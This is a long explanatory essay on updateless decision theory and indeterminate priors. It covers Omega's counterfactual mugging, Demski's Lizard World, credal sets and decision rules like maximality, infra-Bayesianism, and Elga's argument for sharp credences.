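Another of Nesov's readers invented No-mega, who gives you $10,000 if you are the kind of person who would refuse Omega. If your prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to playing Omega's game, paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so you should pay only if p is below about 0.33. Once you meet Omega, you know you haven't met No-mega, but an updateless agent still has to take p into account. Other readers replied that a being with the opposite rule is about equally likely, so the two cancel out.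 That may be right, but it depends on a prior that gives them roughly equal weight.

The prior can also keep mattering for agents who do update, when two worlds produce the same observations forever but differ in what is at stake. The two universes that differ only in whether a distant planet has inhabitants are like this. A reader of Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* gives the example of a God who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. Suppose a lifetime of apples is worth 100 units and the reward is worth 1,000,000. Giving up apples is then best if this God has a weight above 1/10,000. An agent with a weight of 1/1,000 will abstain while one with a weight of 1/100,000 won't, and nothing either of them sees while alive will change these weights.

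### Lizard World

Demski calls the apple example the heaven/hell problem. He thinks updateless agents face a worse problem, which he illustrates with Lizard World, where the lizards admire agents who update on their observations. They generously reward any visitor whose policy is to update, including on Earth.

Suppose the prior gives Lizard World a weight of one in a million and the rest to Earth, where Omega will offer its usual game. The lizards pay $5 billion to anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega. Refusing is worth $5,000,000,000/1,000,000 = $5,000, while paying is worth about $4,950. An updateless agent therefore refuses, even after spending her whole life on Earth. An agent who updates would also refuse, but without needing to consider the lizards.

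One could exclude Lizard World from the prior, but an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior such as Solomonoff's gives some weight to many strange worlds. Demski worries that an updateless agent will obey "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards". A reader objected that there could be as many worlds that punish a given policy as worlds that reward it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he doubts that the rewards and punishments all cancel out. He still expects that in many situations remote possibilities will influence the agent more than her knowledge of her own surroundings does.

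Demski found a similar problem with values. Suppose an agent doesn't yet know whether she values puppies or rainbows, but will find out before she has to act. She gives each possibility a weight of 1/2. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if she values rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if she values puppies. The middle column of the table assumes each set of values concerns only the world where she has those values, while the last column assumes each set concerns both worlds equally.

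| Policy | Values concern one world | Values concern both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever she turns out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

If her values concern both worlds, the best policy is to make rainbows even after she learns that she values puppies. Demski calls hypotheses like this "nosy neighbours". They are hard to dismiss on the caring reading, even though they may seem contrived, because that reading starts from the idea that people care about worlds they will never see.

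### How long should a prior last?

In another of Demski's examples, Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. Over fifty years you would give up $260,000 for a 50% chance of $26 million, so an updateless agent keeps paying. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish. They might feel even more foolish if Omega had used a digit of π, because the alternative would never have been mathematically possible. One reader was happy to keep paying, and another said the case was no different from a single mugging with a recurring payment.

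Demski considers a compromise he calls *Eventual Learning*, in which the agent makes updateless choices using the beliefs she had at some earlier time, and that time moves forward without limit as she gets older. For example, she might always use the beliefs she had at half her present age. If she saw the coin land tails at 25, she would still pay Omega at 40, using her beliefs from age 20, but would stop at about 50. Demski uses this rule to show that an agent can be updateless for a while without ignoring the facts forever, though he doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

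Demski also imagines a critic who says that an updateless agent departs from what is best in her own branch only when she has a good reason. The critic argues that if she updated, she would ignore that reason, which her earlier self would want to prevent. Demski replies that the reason is good only if the prior is good. He adds that nobody has proved that an agent who follows UDT would never want to replace it with another decision theory. He suggests, as one alternative, treating the prior as a bargain between hypotheses, which might lead an agent to pay Omega in some weeks and refuse in others.

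A reader replied that no compromise removes the basic conflict, because each decision either takes a piece of evidence into account or doesn't, and either can lead to a worse outcome. Demski agreed about single decisions, but thinks an agent who faces many decisions can get some of the benefits of both.

### Wyeth's objection

Cole Wyeth makes a more general objection in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. He considers Bayesian reasoning a good standard in many cases, but thinks UDT takes the demand for consistency too far. A prior that captures nothing about reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs. He thinks this is normally tolerable because people with reasonable priors should eventually agree. An updateless agent lacks this protection because her original prior governs her choices however much she learns.

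Wyeth also asks how early the original prior should be. He spent a week talking to people who work on updateless theories and found that they disagreed. On the strongest version, the agent should honour commitments she would have made before she existed, in case someone examined her code when deciding whether to create her. But she would have known nothing about the universe then. If she starts instead from her first days, when she knows a few basic facts, it isn't clear why she doesn't make her commitments then. Wyeth answers that no real agent has time to think through every possible commitment at birth, so she has to work out later what she would have committed to.

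Mathematics makes the problem worse. Dai's algorithm needs what he calls a "mathematical intuition" to estimate what each program will do. Wyeth argues that if the agent also sticks to her early mathematical beliefs, a single error could make her follow a stupid strategy forever.

A defender of the caring reading can answer part of this. If the weights measure caring, they aren't beliefs, so they can't be mistaken in the way Wyeth describes. An agent who cares equally about the heads and tails worlds still wants to help the person in the heads world after learning that the coin landed tails. But this answer doesn't extend to the mathematics, because the agent's values don't determine what a program will do. She still needs some way to correct her early errors about that.

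The defence also assumes that the agent knows from the start how much she cares about each world. A reader of Demski's post describes *open-minded updatelessness* as a way to relax this assumption, and helped to formulate it. This lets an agent revise her prior when she thinks of new possibilities or changes her mind about the principles for choosing priors. Seeing a coin land tails is neither of these, so she could still pay Omega. She could also decide that she had given the lizards too much weight.

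Wyeth prefers an approach called "Son of EDT". The agent uses everything she knows now to choose a policy for the future, and judges each policy by what adopting it would be evidence for. She would commit to paying in muggings she can foresee, but she has no reason to commit to paying once she knows how the coin landed. Wyeth admits that this isn't a clean theory and that it could share many of UDT's problems. If the agent can rewrite herself from the moment of her creation, she may lock in a policy while she still knows almost nothing. He suggests that someone might design a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is wiser, but he doesn't know of one.

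Dai originally recommended applying UDT to all mathematical structures by default, because we can't rule out that they all exist or that we care about them directly. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that he is no longer sure whether UDT is on the right track.

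## What an indeterminate prior is and how an agent acts on one

The usual model of an indeterminate prior is a set of distributions, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a *credal set*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. If every member considers rain more likely than snow, so does the agent. If the members disagree, she has no view about which is more likely.

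### Updating a set of priors

When the agent makes an observation, she discards any distribution in the set that gave it zero probability and applies Bayes' rule to each of the others. The resulting distributions form her new set.

One agent's set could contain the priors of both agents who disagreed about the bet on day 11. Suppose both priors give 0.5 to world C, where a coin toss decides each sunrise. The first gives 0.45 to world A, where the sun always rises, and 0.05 to world B, where it stops on day 11. The second gives them 0.495 and 0.005. If the set contains these two priors and everything between them, the agent's initial credence in darkness on day 11 ranges from 25.5 to 30 percent. After ten sunrises, every prior in the set, once updated, gives C almost no probability, and the range is about 1 to 10 percent.

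She has learned a lot about C and nothing about the ratio of A to B. The range is wider than before because the evidence removed the hypothesis the members agreed on. The bet gains 1 unit if the sun rises and loses 20 if it doesn't, and its value to her now ranges from −1.1 to 0.78.

Some sets of priors are too wide for an agent to learn from. If her credence in a hypothesis includes every value from 0 to 1, it will normally still do so after she sees more evidence, because for each of those values, some member of the set started with a prior extreme enough to reach it after updating.

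### What indeterminacy is not

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that rational agents can have indeterminate beliefs. A belief here is a judgment of how plausible something is, not the odds at which someone would bet. An agent with an indeterminate belief suspends judgment. For example, it doesn't judge whether rain is more likely than a coin landing heads, less likely or equally likely.

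DiGiovanni distinguishes indeterminate credences from several attitudes that are compatible with exact ones. Suppose an agent's credence in rain tomorrow is indeterminate between 0.3 and 0.7. This doesn't mean that she has an exact credence, such as 0.52, that she can't find by introspection, or that the range is her guess about the number she would reach after more thought.

An example from Daniel Ellsberg shows that the difference can affect choices. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference makes sense only if red is more probable than blue, and the second only if red is less probable, so no exact credence fits both, even one the agent doesn't know she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Katie Steele with the point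 that sets of probabilities can make these choices rational only if the beliefs really are indeterminate.

A wide confidence interval is also different from an indeterminate prior, because an agent with a single exact distribution can have a wide interval. Suppose she thinks the objective chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7 and considers every number in that range equally likely. Her credence in rain is then the average, exactly 0.5.

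An exact credence can also be unstable. By Laplace's rule, someone who has never seen a coin tossed has a credence of 1/2 in heads, and so does someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. If each then sees the coin land heads, the first person's credence rises to 2/3 and the second person's only to about 0.505.

Vagueness is harder to separate from indeterminacy because real beliefs may have both. A set from 0.3 to 0.7 has sharp edges, so 0.70 belongs to it but 0.71 doesn't. DiGiovanni suspects that people's beliefs have no such edges, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap, and therefore treats the set as an imperfect model, though a less arbitrary one than a single number. But indeterminacy doesn't require vagueness, since an agent whose set had sharp edges would still suspend judgment about everything on which the set's members disagree.

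### Small improvements

Suppose someone offers this agent a bet that gains 10 units of utility if it rains and loses 8 if it doesn't. With a credence of p in rain, its expected value is

$$10p - 8(1-p) = 18p - 8$$

The bet breaks even at p = 4/9. Refusing it is worth 0, and the value of accepting it ranges from −2.6 to 4.6 over the values of p in the agent's set, so she has no preference between the two.

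Her lack of preference differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would respond to a small bonus. Someone with an exact credence of 4/9 values the bet at 0, so an extra half unit makes her prefer it. For the agent with the set, the same bonus only moves the range to between −2.1 and 5.1. Some members of the set still give the bet a negative value, so she still has no preference. The bonus must exceed 2.6 before every member gives the bet a positive value.

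Weak evidence has the same effect. If she learns something 1.1 times as likely on a day before rain as on a day before dry weather, her range for p moves to between 0.32 and 0.72. Every member has updated, but the set still contains credences on both sides of 4/9. The evidence would have to be almost 1.9 times as likely before rain to bring the whole range up to 4/9. DiGiovanni gives the example of someone who can't say whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower existential risk. If an open letter for a pause goes from nearly 34,000 signatures to 40,000, that is some evidence in favour, but it needn't end her suspended judgment. Research that produces only such weak evidence may not help her decide.

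The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses small improvements to a bet to answer behaviourists, who say that an agent's choices can't distinguish indifference from having no preference. A single choice can't distinguish them, because the agent must either take the bet or leave it. But suppose she accepts the plain bet on one occasion and refuses the improved one on another, with the same evidence and utilities. Anyone with an exact credence who was willing to accept the plain bet would have had to accept the improved one.

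### Four rules for one bet

The members of the agent's set disagree about the rain bet, so she needs a rule for deciding what to do. Theorists have proposed several, including these four:

- *Maximality* rules out an option only if some other option has higher expected value under every prior in the set.
- *E-admissibility*, which comes from Levi, permits an option only if at least one prior in the set makes it the best one available.
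- The *worst-case rule* scores each option by the lowest expected value that any prior in the set gives it, and picks the option with the highest score.
- *Bewley's rule*, named after the economist Truman Bewley, keeps a default option unless every prior in the set favours a change.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known defence of the worst-case rule in 1989. Gilboa has since argued more broadly, in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* (2014), that rationality doesn't imply Bayesianism.

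If the agent can only accept or refuse the rain bet, maximality and E-admissibility both permit either choice. The two rules can give different results when she has a third option. Suppose she can also take a smaller bet that gains 4.5 if it rains and loses 4.5 if it doesn't, with an expected value of 9p − 4.5. The smaller bet is better than refusing if p is above 0.5, and better than the large bet if p is below about 0.39. No credence satisfies both conditions, so the smaller bet is never the best option, and E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality permits it because neither alternative is better than it under every prior.

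| Rule | Refuse | Large bet | Small bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E-admissibility | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worst case | Yes | No | No |
| Bewley, if she starts with no bet | Yes | No | No |
| Bewley, if she already holds the large bet | No | Yes | No |

Maximality seems wrong to permit the small bet. If she tossed a fair coin to choose between the large bet and refusing, she would gain 5 on average if it rains and lose 4 on average if it doesn't, which is half a unit better than the small bet either way. (If the coin toss is one of her options, maximality also rules out the small bet.) E-admissibility avoids this problem, but someone who follows it can't justify rejecting the small bet by naming an alternative she prefers.

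Under the worst-case rule, the agent refuses both bets, because their lowest expected values are −2.6 and −1.8. The rule also explains Ellsberg's pattern of choices. A bet that pays 1 unit on red is worth 1/3, while the same bet on blue is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent prefers red. "Not red" is worth 2/3 and "not blue" at least 1/3, so the agent prefers "not red". The drawback is that the rule values each option using only the prior that gives it the lowest expected value. If the large bet's gain rose from 10 to 18, its expected value would range from −0.2 to 10.2, and the agent would still refuse it.

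Under Bewley's rule, the agent's choice depends on what she already has. Someone must pay her more than 2.6 units to take the large bet, or more than 4.6 to give it up if she already has it. Two agents with the same set of priors and the same utilities can therefore keep making different choices because only one of them started with the bet. The rule also requires the agent to know which option is the default, and for many decisions, such as choosing a policy for a whole life, it isn't clear what the default is.

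DiGiovanni treats maximality as the natural starting point, although it can give very little guidance. Andreas Mogensen compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with giving to the Make-a-Wish Foundation. Bed nets might increase population growth, which would affect natural resources, wild animals, technology and perhaps the risk of extinction. Some plausible ways of weighing these effects favour one charity and some favour the other, so maximality permits a donor who cares equally about everyone who will ever live to give to either.

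Many people find this hard to accept. DiGiovanni replies that maximality gives sensible answers about ordinary goals, since no plausible prior makes walking into the road without looking safer than staying on the pavement. The trouble may come from trying to do what is best for the entire future. An agent can also choose among the permitted options for reasons other than their total consequences, such as a duty to help end an ongoing atrocity. This answer works only if the agent has such reasons and they don't depend on the same unknown consequences.

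### Several ways of caring

On the caring reading, a rainy world and a dry world both exist, and the set contains several ways of dividing care between them. One weighting gives the rainy world 0.3 and another gives it 0.7, but the agent hasn't settled on one. For example, she might care more about simpler worlds without having chosen a universal machine to measure simplicity. She thinks the rain bet is good for the people in one world and bad for those in the other, and she has no exact rate for trading off their interests.

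Her preferences are then *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Economists have studied such preferences since at least 1962, when Robert Aumann published a theory of utility without the completeness axiom. Savage's theorem, which derives exactly one set of weights from an agent's preferences, assumes that she can rank every pair of acts.

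The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one can still apply the theorem to an incomplete ranking by filling in the missing comparisons in every way that satisfies the axioms. Each completed ranking gives one probability function and one utility function, and the full set of these pairs represents the agent's actual, incomplete preferences. If the weights measure caring, each of these probability functions is a caring measure she could have without reversing any preference she already has.

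DiGiovanni notes in a footnote that treating priors as caring measures doesn't imply having a single determinate one. Matolcsi, for instance, expects to settle his own weights only after long reflection. If every reasonable course of reflection would lead him to the same weights, one could say that he already has determinate values but doesn't yet know them. If different courses would lead to different weights, and nothing about him now favours any one of them, his caring measure is indeterminate.

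We can't tell from the agent's choices whether her weights or her utilities are indeterminate. Suppose she gives the rainy and dry worlds exactly 0.5 each, but can't decide how much a unit of good in the rainy world counts compared with one in the dry world. If the ratio could be anything from 3/7 to 7/3, the gaps in her preferences among bets will be the same as if her weight on rain ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

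An updateless agent can also have a set of weightings. She compares whole policies under each original weighting, without updating any of them. When Omega asked for 1 unit after the sun rose on day 11, paying was best for an agent who gave B a ninth of A's weight, but not for one who gave it 1/1,024. If one agent's set includes both weightings, maximality lets her pay or refuse, and no number of later sunrises will settle which is better.

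### Worlds too complex to model

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel use sets for a different purpose in *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and decision-making they introduced in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Many guarantees about learning, including the error bound for Solomonoff's predictor, assume that the true source of the data is among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel point out that this assumption can't hold for an agent that is part of the world it is trying to model. The world contains the agent and may contain things even more complex, so any hypothesis the agent can compute leaves something out.

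They therefore allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. One of their examples is "every other bit is a 0", which corresponds to the set of all distributions on which every other bit is certain to be 0, whatever happens to the remaining bits. An agent can learn and use this pattern without ever having a correct model of the other bits.

To choose a policy, the agent imagines that an adversary called Murphy picks the worst distribution in the set. Suppose a hypothesis implies that the sun will rise on every odd-numbered day and leaves the even-numbered days open. A bet gains 10 if the sun rises and loses 8 if it doesn't. The bet is worth 10 on an odd day, because the sun is certain to rise, and −8 on an even day, because Murphy can pick a distribution in which it doesn't. If the hypothesis is true, these values are guaranteed minimums, and the bet may do better on an even day.

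The agent isn't this pessimistic about everything, because it can have an ordinary prior over such hypotheses, and Murphy controls only what each hypothesis leaves open. If the agent gives this hypothesis a weight of 0.2 and the hypothesis that the sun rises every day a weight of 0.8, the even-day bet is worth 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 10 = 6.4.

Kosoy and Appel found that updating each distribution separately doesn't work well with this rule. In their example, the agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in and has no probabilities for them.

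- In the first environment, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin landed tails, whatever it says. If the coin landed heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. This earns an average of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so the worst case is 0.5. Naming the correct side earns 1 in the first environment but 0.25 in the second. If the coin lands heads, updating removes neither environment, because both gave heads a probability of one half. Either answer now earns 0 in one of the environments, so the worst-case rule no longer favours "tails". A bonus of 0.1 for saying "heads" would make the agent abandon its plan.

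They solve this by having the agent remember how much it expected to earn in the case that didn't happen. If the coin had landed tails, the plan would have contributed 0.5 to the average in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. When the agent adds these amounts, the worst case for saying "tails" after heads is 0.5 again, and the worst case for saying "heads" is 0.25. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore contains more information than a set of distributions. Like an updateless agent, the learner still considers possibilities that its observations have ruled out.

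Kosoy and Appel can also represent predictors such as Omega. They include one environment for each prediction Omega might have made, and give the agent an infinite reward if it ever acts against the prediction. Murphy picks the worst environment for the agent, and so never picks one where the prediction is wrong. In the counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying then guarantees the agent an expected $4,950, while a policy of refusing gets it $0. Kosoy and Appel also make some technical repairs that the construction needs. Brittany Gelb's more recent introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, covers the counterfactual mugging and other problems on which causal or evidential decision theory does badly.

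### Missing probability as ignorance

Solomonoff's prior also produces a set of distributions if one treats its missing probability as ignorance. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) develops this reading while extending AIXI to agents with goals other than maximising a reward signal. On the toy machine with five programs, the probabilities after two sunrises are 0.57 for a third, 0.29 for darkness and 0.14 for a program that stops printing. Researchers usually interpret the missing 0.14 as the agent's chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death.

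Their alternative is that the program has failed to predict anything, so its 0.14 could go to either outcome. The agent's set then contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Her credence in a third sunrise ranges from 0.57, if all the missing probability goes to darkness, to 0.71, if it all goes to the sunrise. Solomonoff's normalisation picks one value in this range, 0.66.

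Suppose a bet gains 2 if the sun rises on day 3 and loses 3 if it doesn't. The bet is worth about 0.32 under the normalised prior. If the missing 0.14 is a chance that the data end, and ending is worth 0, the bet is worth 2 × 0.57 − 3 × 0.29, or about 0.27. But its value ranges from −0.15 to 0.55 over the whole set, so an agent who follows the worst-case rule refuses it.

Wyeth and Hutter calculate worst-case values with the *Choquet integral*, a generalisation of expected value to weights that needn't add up. For a semimeasure ν and a utility function u with bounded values, it equals

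$$\min_{p \,\in\, \mathrm{Core}(\nu)} \mathbb{E}_p[u]$$

where Core(ν) is the set of distributions just described. One gets the same number by treating the missing probability as a chance that the data end, and giving each ending the utility of the worst way the history could have continued. In the example, ending would count as −3, which again makes the bet worth −0.15.

If the original AIXI's rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst possible continuation adds no further reward. The value that AIXI maximises is then exactly the worst-case value over the set, although Hutter didn't design it with ignorance in mind. The worst-case value can also be easier to approximate, because for suitable utility functions an algorithm can approach it from below. This isn't generally possible on the death reading when rewards can be negative.

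Wyeth and Hutter don't claim to have justified the worst-case rule. They admit that ignorance about the missing probability isn't by itself a reason to be pessimistic, and that a good argument for one way of normalising might be a better solution.

In both formal theories, the imprecision comes from a limit on what hypotheses can predict. Kosoy and Appel's learner can't model a world more complex than itself, and no algorithm can filter out all the programs that leave gaps in Solomonoff's prior. For DiGiovanni, imprecision can arise because the considerations for and against a claim conflict, with no way to determine how to weigh them. More computing power wouldn't necessarily help. An appendix to the post, written mostly by Jesse Clifton, suggests that even ideal agents who can instantly work out the expected utility of any policy may have no grounds for choosing a single prior over the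 laws of nature.

An agent can therefore use either formal theory and still have exact starting weights. An infra-Bayesian can give each partial hypothesis an exact weight, and Wyeth and Hutter's set has exact boundaries once someone has chosen a universal machine. DiGiovanni and Clifton's argument also applies to the choice of weights and the choice of machine. An agent who finds several machines equally natural could keep all of their priors in her set instead of picking one.

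## Arguments that an agent needs one determinate prior

Elga opens his case for exact credences with the example of a stranger on the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. He agrees that it is natural to give a range, such as 10 to 80 percent, for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste, but argues that a perfectly rational agent would have an exact credence. Others have reached the same conclusion from theorems about preference, from trades that lose money, and from the way credences respond to evidence.

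### Preferences without gaps

Savage's theorem gives an agent exactly one prior, but it assumes *completeness*, the axiom that for any two acts she prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with an indeterminate prior has gaps in her preferences, so the theorem doesn't apply to her unless rationality requires her to fill them.

One reason to think an agent needs a single determinate prior is that she always has to choose something, and her choice seems to reveal a preference. The philosopher James Joyce, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that we can't tell when a choice reveals a preference without knowing more about the agent's state of mind.

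A defender can instead treat completeness as an ideal, which people fail to reach only because they lack time and computing power. Mark Kaplan thinks this is the wrong ideal. An agent with complete preferences has an exact price for a ticket that pays if the next object is toothpaste, and so an exact credence that it will be. Kaplan argues that if the evidence doesn't support any exact number, she is "not giving evidence its due".

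A subjective Bayesian can reply that the number comes from her prior and was never supposed to come from the evidence. This reply fairly defends an agent who fills the gaps, but it doesn't show that an agent has to fill them.

### Policies that nothing beats in every world

A *complete-class theorem* leads to a prior without assuming that the agent can compare all acts. In *Complete Class* (2018), Abram Demski calls theorems of this kind the best justification for Bayesian decision theory. The theorem applies to an agent with finitely many possible worlds and acts, whose policy has some expected utility in each world. A *Pareto improvement* on a policy is another policy that does better in at least one world and worse in none. It seems irrational to turn down a Pareto improvement. The theorem implies that if the agent's policy has no Pareto improvement, it has the highest expected utility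 under some prior.

An example with two worlds, adapted from Demski's, shows how this works.

| Act | Utility in world 1 | Utility in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 10 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 |

Middle is not the best option under any prior. If world 1 has weight w, Left is worth 9w + 1 and Right is worth 10 − 9w, so the better of the two is always worth at least 5.5, which is more than Middle is worth. Neither Left nor Right is a Pareto improvement on Middle, because each does worse than Middle in one of the worlds. But tossing a fair coin to choose between them is a Pareto improvement, because it gives an expected 5.5 in both worlds.

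The general proof is geometrical. Treat each policy as a point, with its expected utility in each world as a coordinate.

1. The agent can randomise between any two policies, so the points she can reach form a *convex* set, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.
2. Take a policy with no Pareto improvement. The points that would improve on it form another convex set, and she can't reach any of them, so the two sets don't overlap.
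3. A flat surface can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. The slope of this surface gives rates of exchange between utility in one world and utility in another.
4. Scale these rates so that they sum to 1. They are now a prior, and the policy has the highest expected utility under it.

In the example, the surface is the line between Left and Right. Moving along it trades utility in the two worlds one for one, so the prior assigns 1/2 to each.

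The theorem is weaker than it looks as an argument for a determinate prior. Left is the best act under every prior that gives world 1 a weight of at least 1/2, so choosing Left doesn't show which of those priors the agent has. If she tosses the coin, 1/2 is the only prior that fits, but she may have tossed it because she had no idea which world was more likely. Demski himself writes that the theorem is an argument only for "some" prior.

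An agent with a set of priors can also meet the theorem's requirement. She can choose any policy that is best under one of her priors, as long as that prior gives every world a positive weight. A Pareto improvement on that policy would have higher expected utility under the same prior, so none exists. Her behaviour from then on fits a single prior, even though she has no more confidence in it than in the others.

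Demski proves the theorem only for finite sets and says the case for Bayesianism is weaker for unbounded ones, but the universal prior covers infinitely many worlds. The proof also assumes that the agent already has exact utilities within each world and coins with known probabilities, although Demski sketches a way to drop both assumptions.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument concerns an agent who makes two decisions in a row. Let H be some claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and let p be a credence in H. If the agent takes bet A, she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. If she takes bet B, she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. Someone offers her bet A and, as soon as she has decided whether to take it, bet B. She knows all this in advance, cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and won't change her mind about H between the two offers.

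| Bets accepted | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −$10 | $15 | 15 − 25p | p is below 0.4 |
| B only | $15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 | p is above 0.6 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | 5 | p is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

The argument has three premises.

1. A perfectly rational agent in this situation accepts at least one of the bets.
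2. If a rational agent can have an indeterminate credence, there must be an acceptable rule for which choices it permits.
3. Every such rule either allows her to refuse both bets or is unacceptable for some other reason.

An agent with an exact credence satisfies the first premise. She accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, and every value of p meets at least one of these conditions. But suppose her credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. If she applies maximality or E-admissibility to each bet separately, she may refuse both and give up a sure $5.

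Some defenders of indeterminate credences accept this result. Levi denied that an agent must use the same probability distribution in both decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld mentions a remark attributed to General George Marshall, that a coward is someone who won't take either side of a bet, and comments that "cowards may be rational". Elga finds it implausible that a rational agent could refuse both bets, but admits he has no further argument for the first premise.

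In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they defend rules that allow but do not require the agent to refuse both bets.

Elga's support for the third premise is a survey of rules that would stop her from refusing both. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, which is 45 percent here. She would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. If it was suspicious to require an exact credence, Elga argues, it is just as suspicious to require an exact price. (He later acknowledged Sarah Moss's point that an agent who follows the midpoint rule may not even bet like someone with exact credences.)

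Another proposal is that acting narrows the agent's range of credences. When she refuses A, her range narrows to between 0.6 and 0.8, so she will accept B. Elga objects that her choice isn't evidence about H. By the same rule, someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, or of a dry day by putting on a suede jacket.

An agent might keep her range of probabilities and plan to accept bet B if she refuses bet A. Elga answers with the case of Sally, who cares only about money and is very unsure whether it will rain. In one situation, she has just refused A and someone offers her B. In another, B is the only bet she has been offered. The plan requires her to accept B in the first situation, but she may refuse it in the second. Yet accepting B has the same consequences in both situations, and so does refusing it. Elga sees no reason why breaking a plan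 should count against refusing B if Sally doesn't mind breaking plans. He compares a bare rule against breaking plans to a bare rule against breaking mirrors.

He gives the same reply to the suggestion that each refusal is rational on its own but the sequence of two refusals isn't. This, too, would make Sally's earlier choice matter when nothing she cares about depends on it.

The survey contains a mistake. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that his argument does not rule out the worst-case rule if the agent thinks ahead. An agent with a credence between 0.1 and 0.8 does this by reasoning backwards from the second bet.

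- If she has accepted A, refusing B leaves her with A alone, which is worth −$5 in the worst case, while accepting B guarantees her $5. So she will accept B.
- If she has refused A, accepting B is worth −$7.50 in the worst case, while refusing it is worth 0. So she will refuse B.
- Accepting A therefore leads to a sure $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so she accepts A.

Sally's earlier choice matters here even if she gives her plans no special weight, because holding bet A changes how taking bet B would affect her. Elga points out a different problem with the worst-case rule, which is that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

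The updateless agents from the earlier discussion of evidence can also avoid refusing both bets, because they compare whole policies. Accepting both bets beats refusing both under every prior, so maximality rules out the policy of refusing both and permits the other three. However, the agent has to remember which policy she chose. If she refuses A because she plans to accept B, but then chooses a policy afresh when B arrives, she may refuse B too.

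Elga could ask such an agent the question he asks about Sally. But an updateless agent with an exact prior also considers possibilities that were open earlier, as when she pays Omega after the coin has landed tails. Anyone who accepts that kind of choice can't reject the policy solution just because it depends on more than the present consequences.

### Trading down

A *money pump* is a series of trades that an agent is willing to make one at a time, although together they are certain to leave her worse off. In the standard example, the agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and will pay a little for each swap, so she ends up paying to get back the option she started with. Incomplete preferences can have a similar effect.

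The agent with the rain bet (gain 10, lose 8), whose credence in rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, had no preference between the bet and nothing, with or without a bonus of half a unit. If she holds the bet and the bonus, maximality lets her give up both for nothing and then accept the bet without the bonus. She has then lost half a unit through two permitted trades. A trader could keep lowering the terms by half a unit each round, and she could lose 5 units before the bet became worse than nothing under every prior.

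Unlike the agent with cyclic preferences, this agent may refuse the trade at each step. The money pump shows that maximality permits a sure loss when she applies it to one trade at a time, but a defender of determinate priors needs to show that she can't reasonably prevent that loss.

She could try to prevent it by thinking ahead. If she is sure she will make the second trade, the first trade amounts to giving away half a unit, so she refuses. But her preferences don't determine whether she will make the second trade, so she may be unsure and give it a probability of q. At a credence of 0.3, keeping the package is worth −2.1 and starting to trade is worth −2.6q. Starting is better if q is below about 0.81, and maximality then still permits it.

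A better rule takes past choices into account by forbidding the agent to take any option that is worse under every prior than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the bet with the bonus, she may not take the plain bet. The rule also works in Elga's example, because by refusing A she turns down the chance to end up with both bets, so she may no longer choose to end up with neither.

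Someone who has nothing and never owned the bonus may still take the plain bet, so the rule treats two agents with the same present options differently. This is the objection Elga raised about Sally. Advocates of *resolute choice*, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reply that people who keep their plans satisfy their desires better than people who don't. Critics call resolute choice a kind of rule-worship, because it requires an agent to follow a plan even when breaking it would serve her better at the time.

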